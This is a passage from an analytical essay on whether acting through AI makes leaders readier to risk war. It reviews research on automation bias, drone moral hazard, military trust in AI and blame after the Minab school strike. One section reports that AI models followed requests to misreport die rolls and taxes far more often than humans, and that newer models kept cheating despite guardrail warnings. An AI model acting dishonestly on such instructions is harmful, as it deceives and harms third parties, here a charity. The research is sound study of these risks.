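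The size of the effect is uncertain. The overall difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), although the difference in how they changed between rounds was significant (*p* = 0.015). Bagnari de Seabra also dropped seven people as outliers because they had picked more than 52 cards. Six of them had played without the chatbot, so excluding them made the group without AI look more cautious than it was.

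Chatbot users with a better opinion of AI chose more cards, about eight more for each point on a five-point scale. Villa and colleagues found something similar about expectations. But participants gave their opinions after the game, so some may have rated AI more highly because they had just won.

Bagnari de Seabra describes three earlier experiments with mixed results. Cui (2022) found that people made more cautious financial choices when the chatbot advising them seemed more human. Elder and colleagues (2024) found that an AI's reliability had only a limited effect on betting, and that people with the less reliable system took more risk. Folomeeva and colleagues (2022) compared advice from an AI with advice from an "expert trader" in a stock-market task. People risked more money with the AI, but only when they agreed with its recommendation. This experiment is the most relevant to the prime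 minister, who has replaced an admiral's advice with a machine's and already wanted to stop the building work.

### Readiness to start a confrontation

A card game has no opponent who can get angry. The closest military comparison is the drone, which lets a government send an aircraft into danger without risking a pilot. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force because they seem less risky to the government that owns them. A working paper from CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, notes that drones also gave American policymakers options where they previously had none, or none as simple.

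Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this a moral hazard effect, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when protected from the consequences. His paper *Wargame of Drones* (2022) cites studies which found that American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. One of them, *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017), examined how George W. Bush's and Barack Obama's attitudes to risk affected their use of uncrewed weapons during the war in Afghanistan.

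This evidence is about readiness to use force, so it is closer to the prime minister's decision than any of the AI experiments. It doesn't fully isolate the effect of feeling safe, though, because drones are often cheaper as well as safer. A Predator drone cost just over $4 million, while a crewed aircraft that could do similar reconnaissance cost $17 million. Supporting a drone mission in place of a crewed one also isn't the same as supporting a mission that would otherwise not have happened.

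Lin-Greenberg's own experiments concern what happens after a drone is lost. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Many things could explain why Russia responded differently, so Lin-Greenberg designed a wargame in which only the type of aircraft changed.

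He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, and all three of the other teams did. If three teams were going to choose strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly the three crewed-plane teams would be 1 in 35.

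The teams that had lost a drone preferred diplomatic protests, extra patrols or a show of force. They joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The teams that had lost a crew spoke more angrily and accepted more risk, for instance by sending troops across the border to recover the bodies. But even they chose targets they thought would limit casualties on the other side.

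Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers about a similar scenario. They also favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference. Neither the survey nor the wargame included an opponent who could respond, and the participants were military officers and staff, who advise on such decisions but don't usually make the final one.

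On this evidence, drones may make confrontations more frequent but milder. Whether that raises the overall risk of war depends on how much more frequent and how much milder they become. In the invented example used earlier, a leader with human staff ran a 4% risk of war over two confrontations. If drones cut the risk in each from 2% to 0.5%, eight confrontations would carry about the same total risk, and ten would carry 4.9%.

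That calculation probably understates the risk of war from using drones, because it assumes that each confrontation carries the same chance of war, however many there are. Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that repeated losses could provoke a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones to spare. He also reports another wargame in which rivals were more willing to shoot at drones because they didn't expect much retaliation. Drones may therefore embolden rivals as well as the country that sends them, and rivals would start some of the extra incidents.

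Drones make leaders readier to take risks but also more restrained in retaliating for losses. An AI delegate could have the first effect without the second. Governments can tolerate losing a drone because nobody was aboard. The prime minister's delegate may make her readier to send the frigates, but the frigates still carry sailors. If a missile hits one, she will face the kind of loss after which every team in the wargame recommended a military strike. Her retaliation would be more restrained only if she sent uncrewed vessels instead, whether or not an AI gave the orders.

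## How far do soldiers and officials trust AI recommendations?

People answering questions about films trusted a bad chatbot far too much, but they had no relevant training and almost nothing to lose. Soldiers and officials may be harder to mislead. If they trust a machine no more than its reliability warrants, the second link of the argument, that trust exceeds reliability, is weaker than the chatbot experiments suggest. What a leader's staff believe matters as well as what she believes, because officers would probably help to choose the prime minister's delegate and would be in the room when she used it. Several teams of researchers have tested military people directly, and most found less blind trust than critics of military AI had feared, although some of the measurements are less precise than they appear.

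### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants learned a few distinguishing features, such as the shape of the tail, and practised on five pictures with no time limit. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer.

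The recommendation supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The researchers randomly varied the adviser, the description and whether the recommendation was correct, so they could compare how people reacted to equally good advice from a machine and from a person.

Overall, people changed their answers 23% of the time. A well-tested human analyst persuaded them most often. But when the adviser was still in testing, they were more willing to listen to an AI than to a human, perhaps because they expected a human to make more mistakes than an AI when only partly trained.

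Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. They scored each participant on an index that combined a short quiz, familiarity with AI from the news and other people, and experience with programming and with AI applications. They estimate that otherwise average people changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time if they had the lowest scores, 25% if they had moderate scores, and 16% if they had the highest.

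They interpret this curve as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know something trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned when to check it. A head of government who has attended a few briefings and uses a chatbot to draft speeches might well be in the group that trusts AI too much.

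However, the curve is only indirect evidence of automation bias, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, where people used the AI well. Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice, with accuracy rising from around 50% to nearly 70%.

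The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also based on very few participants. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 people in the survey answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% figure therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers chose to fit.

Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice picture right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for people who got none right. The average participant got 2.65 of the five right, barely better than guessing. It was therefore often reasonable for participants to listen to an adviser that had supposedly passed extensive tests. The prime minister, who knows little about the rival's captains, is in a similar position.

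### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the rounds with AI advice in which a careful person could see the right answer.

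| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (regression estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Kahn and colleagues' main figures, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for civilians, understate how often people followed the AI's advice when it was wrong. They are percentages of all rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those rounds. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9% of their 516 rounds with AI advice but 7.8% of the 258 or so in which the advice was wrong. The regression also uses only the rounds with wrong advice, so it gives similar figures after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.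 In all these figures, cadets were less than half as likely as civilians to follow the AI into a mistake.

The figures for rejecting correct advice have a worse problem, because Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly before the AI agreed therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The totals also suggest this. If about 258 of the cadets' rounds came with correct advice, the paper's 229 rejections would mean that they turned down nearly nine correct recommendations in ten, which is hard to believe of people who had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice.

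A rough correction is to assume that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers. Correct advice would then have contradicted them only about 59 times. They changed their answers about 29 times, so they would have rejected about half of the corrections they needed. The same calculation suggests that the civilians, who got 52% right in practice, rejected about four-fifths. These estimates could easily be off by a fair amount, but they suggest that both groups did cling to their own answers. They also suggest that the cadets were less averse to the algorithm than the civilians, whereas the paper finds no difference between the groups.

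Military education may explain why the cadets did better, but Kahn and colleagues accept that the comparison can't establish this. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI's mistakes much more familiar. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, so they needed less advice. The gap remains after the regression adjusts for this skill, but the adjustment relies on five practice pictures, which are a crude measure.

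Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, and cared little whether it was a human or an AI. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The cadets' behaviour looks like the calibrated trust one would want from an officer, but they were trusting a description of the testing. The well-tested advisers in this experiment were no more accurate than the others, because the researchers had set the accuracy of each recommendation at random. The prime minister's officers would have to rely on a similar description when judging a delegate that had never been through a real crisis.

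### When civilian lives are at stake

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding features that explained the system's recommendations reduced this aversion.

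*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system, but the difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

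This caution wasn't necessarily a mistake. An officer who hesitates to kill civilians on a machine's recommendation may have good reason to doubt that the machine is better than a human analyst. Either way, the participants became more sceptical as the stakes rose, which counts against the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests.

More senior officers also express conditional trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. In a conjoint experiment, each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions randomly varied the technology's purpose, its accuracy, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died, among other things, which let Lushenko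 separate the effect of each feature.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Average trust was 0.68 when humans shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, with the highest number lowering trust by 0.31 compared with two deaths or fewer. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, so there was little sign that officers trust AI more because they fear falling behind.

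Lushenko presents these results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but his officers' task differed from the prime minister's. She must decide how far to trust her delegate before she knows how the confrontation will end, while they judged a technology after reading what it had done, including how many people it had killed. Rating trust on a scale is also easier than acting on it, and Lushenko acknowledges that his survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis.

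Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, another legal scholar, argue that even officers who distrust each recommendation may use more force with AI than without it. Armies have often left lawful targets alone partly because they couldn't find them all. Shereshevsky imagines a human team that identifies a hundred targets a year and an AI system that generates fifty a day. That would be over 18,000 a year, so officers who turned down nine out of ten would still approve about 1,800. He stresses that the argument is theoretical, but it resembles the point about how many confrontations a leader enters, since a sceptical leader could still act more often if her delegate kept finding opportunities her staff would have missed.

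### Teaching people how much to trust a machine

If people trust a system too much because they have seen it succeed repeatedly, one remedy is to let them see it fail. In a small experiment on nuclear early warning, 113 people, most without relevant expertise, imagined five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had less than two minutes to study 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Two of the three groups also saw a risk estimate supposedly from an AI. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. In the test crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended striking first.

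Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% (about 11 people) launched, compared with 8.8% (about 3) of those without an AI and 9.1% (about 4) of those whose AI had earlier raised an obviously false alarm. These groups were small. No group received the same advice from a human expert, so some of the effect may be deference to any adviser with a good record. Still, a single failure seems to have been enough to make people look at the indicators again.

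That remedy is easy to apply, and trainers can stage a failure even for a system that hasn't yet had one. It would be most useful for a system that had handled twenty minor incidents perfectly. However, participants experienced the false alarm and took the test within one short session, whereas a prime minister might have to remember her training for years. She might also decide that the engineers had fixed whatever went wrong.

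Explanations are harder to assess as a remedy. The Israeli experiments suggest that more information makes military personnel more willing to act on an AI's recommendation. This improves calibration if the information helps them tell sound recommendations from bad ones, but if it would have reassured them just as much about a bad one, they have gone from trusting too little to trusting too much. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation, which is encouraging, but we can't tell from a rise in approvals whether people approved the right strikes.

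Kahn and colleagues' article on cadets cites research that found the best designs make users question an AI's output and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. If the prime minister asked her AI delegate why the rival would back down, it might produce a fluent paragraph about the rival's fuel shortage, but she would learn more by having someone check whether the shortage was real.

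Organisations also influence how far their members trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the US Navy's Aegis combat system. Both are highly automated, but the Army leaned towards trusting Patriot itself, while the Navy leaned towards trusting the Aegis crew. Training and doctrine can therefore bias operators before they make any decision.

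Deferring to automation and favouring human judgement have both led to fatal errors. In 2003 failures in Patriot's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say the Army's practice of defaulting to the automated settings also helped to cause them. The crew of the USS Vincennes disbelieved Aegis when they shot down the Iranian airliner. So a rule that favours human judgement prevents some errors and allows others. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that organisations can reduce automation bias, but that accidents remain possible, particularly when people are under stress. Nearly everyone involved in an international crisis would be under stress.

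Senior commanders, rather than operators, may make the most important decision about trust. Israel's Lavender system searches databases of suspected combatants and recommends targets. Early press reports suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In the cadet article, Kahn and colleagues judge that those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, even an operator whose trust perfectly matched the system's reliability would have made little difference, because commanders had already decided how much certainty was enough. Experiments on individual operators can't detect whether commanders trust a system too much.

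There is some evidence that senior people can trust a machine too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. Autopilot assists drivers, who are still supposed to watch the road. McNeill wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and admitted this was not a recommended use. Weeks later, a driver who had been watching a film died in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot. McNeill presumably knew the system's limits better than most of his customers, but an apparently flawless drive still made him careless.

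In Britain, the Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its branches for embezzlement. The system didn't use AI, but the Post Office was readier to believe that hundreds of branch managers had stolen money than that the software was wrong. Seniority didn't make its leaders more sceptical, and their subordinates' protests didn't change their minds. This is closer to the prime minister's situation than the aircraft task is, because she too might have to choose between what a system reports and what her own officers tell her. However, the case concerns trust in a system's reports, not in its ability to stop a conflict.

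### Experienced officials in a crisis game

In *Algorithmic Stability*, the Washington think tank CSIS reports on two crisis games it held in early 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They represented Green State, a fictional nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers had decided all of Purple's moves in advance, and Purple escalated whatever the players did.

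In the first round, players chose three responses to the dispute from a list of 24, which ranged from quiet diplomacy to military moves. Purple then attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the last round, it struck Green's own radars, airfields and ports and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The two groups of players differed only in their intelligence about Purple's AI. One group knew how capable it was, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple was using it.

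The groups didn't differ significantly in the mix or average strength of their first responses, their choice of which parts of Purple's military network to attack, or their estimates of how likely nuclear escalation was. The only significant difference came in the last round, when the group that knew less about Purple's AI chose a more aggressive conventional response. These players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that hitting harder would prevent worse fighting.

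CSIS takes the results as evidence that AI isn't inherently escalatory, but the games can't support so broad a conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without it. CSIS also didn't vary the AI on the players' side or how much they trusted it, and the four-link argument depends on that trust.

The games were also too small to rule out moderate effects. If each group had about 15 players and 30% of one group chose an aggressive option, about 80% of the other group would have had to choose it for the researchers to have a good chance of finding a statistically significant difference. CSIS acknowledges that it needs more observations and recommends future games with different levels of AI, including none.

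In the last round, the players expected a stronger strike to end the conflict, so they believed they had some control over escalation even without an AI delegate to encourage them. This slightly supports the objection that leaders are already confident enough. But the players chose the strike after Purple had attacked their country, when doing nothing also looked dangerous, whereas the prime minister could safely have left her frigates in port.

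None of the participants in these studies had to decide whether to begin a confrontation. Most reacted to a single recommendation about an aircraft or a target, and many were cadets or civilians in their early twenties. The CSIS players were experienced and managed a crisis, but it had already begun when the game started. The Israeli personnel might be less cautious in the prime minister's position. They were most wary of the machine when a strike was likely to harm many civilians, whereas her delegate tells her that serious harm is unlikely. An experiment closer to her case would give experienced officials the same one-in-a-hundred estimate, telling half that it came from an admiral and half that it came from an AI able to recall the ships. It would then record how many in each group sent the frigates.

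## Does acting through an AI weaken a leader's sense of responsibility?

A leader could know exactly how dangerous a confrontation is and still be more willing to enter it when an AI acts for her, because she would feel less guilty or expect less blame if it went badly. Giving her accurate information about the AI wouldn't make her more cautious, because she already understands the danger.

Acting through an AI could weaken a leader's sense of responsibility in three ways. The prime minister might feel that the delegate, rather than she, caused any deaths at the shoal. She might expect voters to blame the delegate or the company that built it. Or she might give it a vague order to stop the building work, and leave it to work out that this means ramming a barge. These may well occur together, but they need different remedies. The threat of a public inquiry might deter a leader who hopes to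 escape blame, but it would have much less effect on one who feels she did nothing wrong.

### Distance from the harm

A *moral buffer* is distance that a machine puts between a person and the consequences of a decision, which weakens the person's sense of responsibility. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that software can create this buffer by keeping the harm out of sight and by seeming to make the decision itself. One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended doctors to use it only for consultation, but Cummings fears that doctors who have seen it get many cases right could come to feel that the computer had made the decision to turn off a patient's life support.

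Cummings's evidence for the effect of distance comes partly from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. By her account, 70% of volunteers refused when they could see the victim, but only 35% refused when they could not. Her evidence that people hold machines responsible is thinner, coming mainly from interviews with 29 computer science students, who thought computers were at least partly to blame for computer errors.

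A missile operator who watches a screen a thousand miles from the target is much further from the harm than a soldier with a rifle. For a head of government, an AI delegate adds almost no physical distance, because the prime minister would be in her office in the capital whether the delegate or an admiral gave the frigates their orders. But the delegate might remove the admiral from the decision. He may know some of the crews, and she has to look at him while she decides whether to risk their lives. If a moral buffer affects leaders at all, it probably comes from losing these face-to-face conversations.

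Having to answer for a decision can also make people rely on machines more carefully. Cummings describes a flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation-bias errors than the others and performed better overall. An elected leader has to justify her decisions to parliament and the press, which should give her some of the same protection. A dictator faces much less questioning, and so does an elected leader whose confrontation stays secret.

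### Cheating through a machine

The most extensive experiments on delegating wrongdoing to AI involve small sums of money. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies, which had more than 8,000 participants according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's announcement. Many of the studies used a die-roll task. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60.

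In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program report for them. Some of those using the program wrote a rule for every possible roll, so to cheat they had to write something like "if the die shows one, report six". Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The rest set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

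| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Program, with a rule for each roll | About 75% |
| Program, with a choice of example reports | About 50% |
| Program, with a dial from accuracy to profit | 12–16% |

In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were roughly as dishonest as the people in the first study who had to delegate. The first study assigned people at random, so its results can't be explained by people inclined to cheat choosing the dial.

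The result for the dial looks a little worse than it is, because Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they set it all the way to accuracy. Moving it a single notch away counted as partial cheating. Some people who did that may not have thought they were asking for a lie, but this is close to the researchers' own explanation, that a dial lets people ask for more money without saying they want false reports. The main findings also held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

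Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt and how much they feared punishment, and found no clear pattern in the answers. The studies give good evidence that people will ask a machine to do things they wouldn't do themselves, but they don't establish whether people do so because they feel less responsible or because they expect less blame.

### Is the effect peculiar to machines?

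People are also more dishonest when another person acts for them, according to earlier research mentioned in the Max Planck announcement. A prime minister can already give an admiral a vague order, so using an AI instead makes her less responsible only if she would ask it for something she wouldn't ask of him.

Köbis and colleagues tested this by having 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that people asked the AI to cheat more than the human. However, because each person wrote both sets of instructions, some may have wanted to be consistent, which would hide a difference.

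In a second task, cheating meant less money for the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, on which they owed a 35% tax that went to the charity. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and an AI to declare 82.9%. The difference was statistically significant but small.

These results suggest that how people give instructions matters much more than whether the agent is a machine. A prime minister would probably instruct her delegate in ordinary language, so the share who cheated in their written instructions, about a quarter, is a better guide to her behaviour than the 84–88% who cheated with the dial. But military systems can also have dials. Israeli commanders appear to have chosen how much certainty they required from Lavender, and a delegate could easily have a setting for how much risk to accept. A leader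 could then accept more risk without ever having to say which ships she was willing to lose.

A leader could also avoid giving an aggressive order by choosing an aggressive delegate. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people pick a human or machine agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. People preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

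Machine agents were much more likely than human agents to carry out requests to cheat. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 93% of machine agents complied in the die-roll task, compared with 42% of humans. In the tax task, 61% of machines and 26% of humans complied. Most of the humans refused even though the researchers paid them to follow instructions.

The researchers then added warnings, known as guardrails, to try to stop four AI models from cheating. The mildest reminded the model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, and the strictest forbade it to misreport the rolls under any circumstances. The researchers put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the participant's instructions. In the die-roll task, GPT-4, the oldest model, usually became honest with any of the warnings. The three newer models still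 usually cheated unless the strictest warning came at the end of the participant's instructions. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

A general rule against reckless escalation might therefore do little to restrain the prime minister's delegate. A ban on ramming would probably work better, but only if someone had thought of ramming beforehand. The prime minister has no reason to add the ban if she kept her order vague on purpose. The delegate's faithfulness doesn't help either, because being faithful partly means obeying her.

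A leader in war would also be delegating a different kind of act from the participants in these tasks. The participants could gain 25 cents or a little untaxed income by doing something they knew was dishonest. A prime minister who sends three frigates to a disputed shoal may be acting lawfully and may think she is right to do so. She would then have less guilt to escape than the participants did, except over the parts of the operation she would prefer not to know about.

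### Who takes the blame

Leaders who expect the machine to take the blame may be wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame a nearby human who had little control over it. That person serves as a *moral crumple zone*, absorbing the blame and protecting the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

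Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, and the operators had to judge it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident.

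Accounts of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner, differ in a similar way. Kahn and colleagues stress that the crew disbelieved a combat system that was right. Cummings blames the display, which didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The crew had to work that out in the middle of combat, and they thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Both accounts may be true, but the second places much less blame on the crew.

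A leader who thinks ahead may expect more blame for using a delegate than for using an admiral, and become more careful. If the delegate's frigates rammed a barge and people died, the prime minister might hope that the blame would stop with the captains. But if the delegate had been steering them and had replaced most of the staff between her and the ships, she would be the nearest person with any control. She could dismiss an admiral who had failed her, whereas dismissing software would only lead people to ask why she had trusted it. The public might share the Israeli personnel's wariness of machine-recommended strikes likely to kill civilians.

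### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the cause was outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as a military target because the site once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. Satellite images show that the school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016.

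AI's role in the strike is much less clear. Senior US officials said the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*), but that doesn't establish what Maven did in this strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). The same article relays a UN mission's finding that there were grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

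President Trump at first blamed Iran. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) checked his claim and reported that journalists and news researchers had found evidence that a Tomahawk missile hit the area around the school. Only the United States, among the countries in the war, had Tomahawks. When a reporter asked Trump about the inquiry's early findings, he replied, "I don't know about that," according to The New York Times (2026).

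Most of the other accounts come from anonymous sources. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, and notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence had gone unheeded for the sake of "expediency", although the alerts were built into the Pentagon's targeting software. If the sources are right, the software had flagged the problem and people overrode it. In a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT, an official said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

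An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly found that reliance on Palantir's AI system contributed to the strike, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to staff who work to prevent civilian harm. IBTimes UK's headline, *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), mentions only the AI, the opposite of Semafor's.

The organisations involved deflected responsibility or answered in general terms. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude model Maven reportedly used at the time, said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played, and that a human makes the final decision. Amnesty International USA accused him of being quick to shift blame to the military. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about flaws in its target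 databases, a spokesperson referred only to the thorough work of its analysts, according to The Decoder.

Congress has been unable to settle the matter. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but O'Connor found that the Pentagon still hadn't published them by late November.

Hardly anyone in this dispute has offered the excuse Cummings feared, that the computer made the decision. Most of the sources and the software makers blamed people, as Elish would predict. But in her examples the blame falls on operators the public can identify, and here it has mostly fallen on an unnamed "human" in a long chain. AI only partly explains this, because an old database and several layers of reviewers could have made it just as hard on their own to say who was at fault. Maven added two companies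 to the chain, and at least one of them says it doesn't know how the military used its product.

Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most, whether a person or a machine made the decision. After the strike, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These changes may well prevent another error of this kind, but if one occurs, investigators will have an additional system to examine.

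None of these reports suggests that Trump chose the school as a target, or that he went to war because he expected to escape blame. The strike was one of more than a thousand on the first day. Voters still seem to have held him responsible for the war as a whole. O'Connor reports that both Trump and Vice President JD Vance have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections. Leaders who draw lessons from Minab may therefore conclude that they can avoid blame for particular deaths but not for the decision to fight. That would tempt them more to be careless about how a delegate conducts a confrontation than to start one, but at the shoal a single careless ramming could turn the confrontation into a war.

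## Have new military technologies made leaders too confident before wars?

Several governments have entered wars with new technology, expecting a quick victory, and then fought for far longer than they had planned. These wars test the four-link argument better than a card game or a survey does, because real leaders made the decisions. But an unexpectedly long war doesn't prove that technology made leaders overconfident. They must have expected a short or controllable war partly because of the technology, and that expectation must have made them more willing to fight. The technology's role is usually the hardest to establish, because leaders have always had other reasons for optimism.

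An experiment offers some evidence that people who expect to win are more willing to fight. In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues had 200 volunteers each lead an imaginary country in a dispute with another player's country over diamonds. Before playing, the volunteers predicted where they would rank among all 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th. Those who went on to start wars predicted 60th on average, and those who avoided war predicted 75th. Volunteers who predicted higher ranks also tended to perform worse in the game.

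The peaceful players were also overconfident, but less so. The researchers measured confidence instead of assigning it at random, so competitiveness might explain both the high predictions and the attacks. Men were more overconfident than women, but testosterone didn't predict expectations within either sex. No player had a new weapon, and the players predicted how well they would do, not whether they could stop a war once it had started.

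### Railways in 1914

Germany's leaders expected to have to fight France and Russia at once. Their war plan, usually named after Alfred von Schlieffen, a former chief of the General Staff, used railways to fight them one at a time. Trains would carry most of the army to the western border, and it would march through Belgium and defeat France in about six weeks. It would then cross Germany by rail to fight the Russians, whom the planners expected to mobilise slowly.

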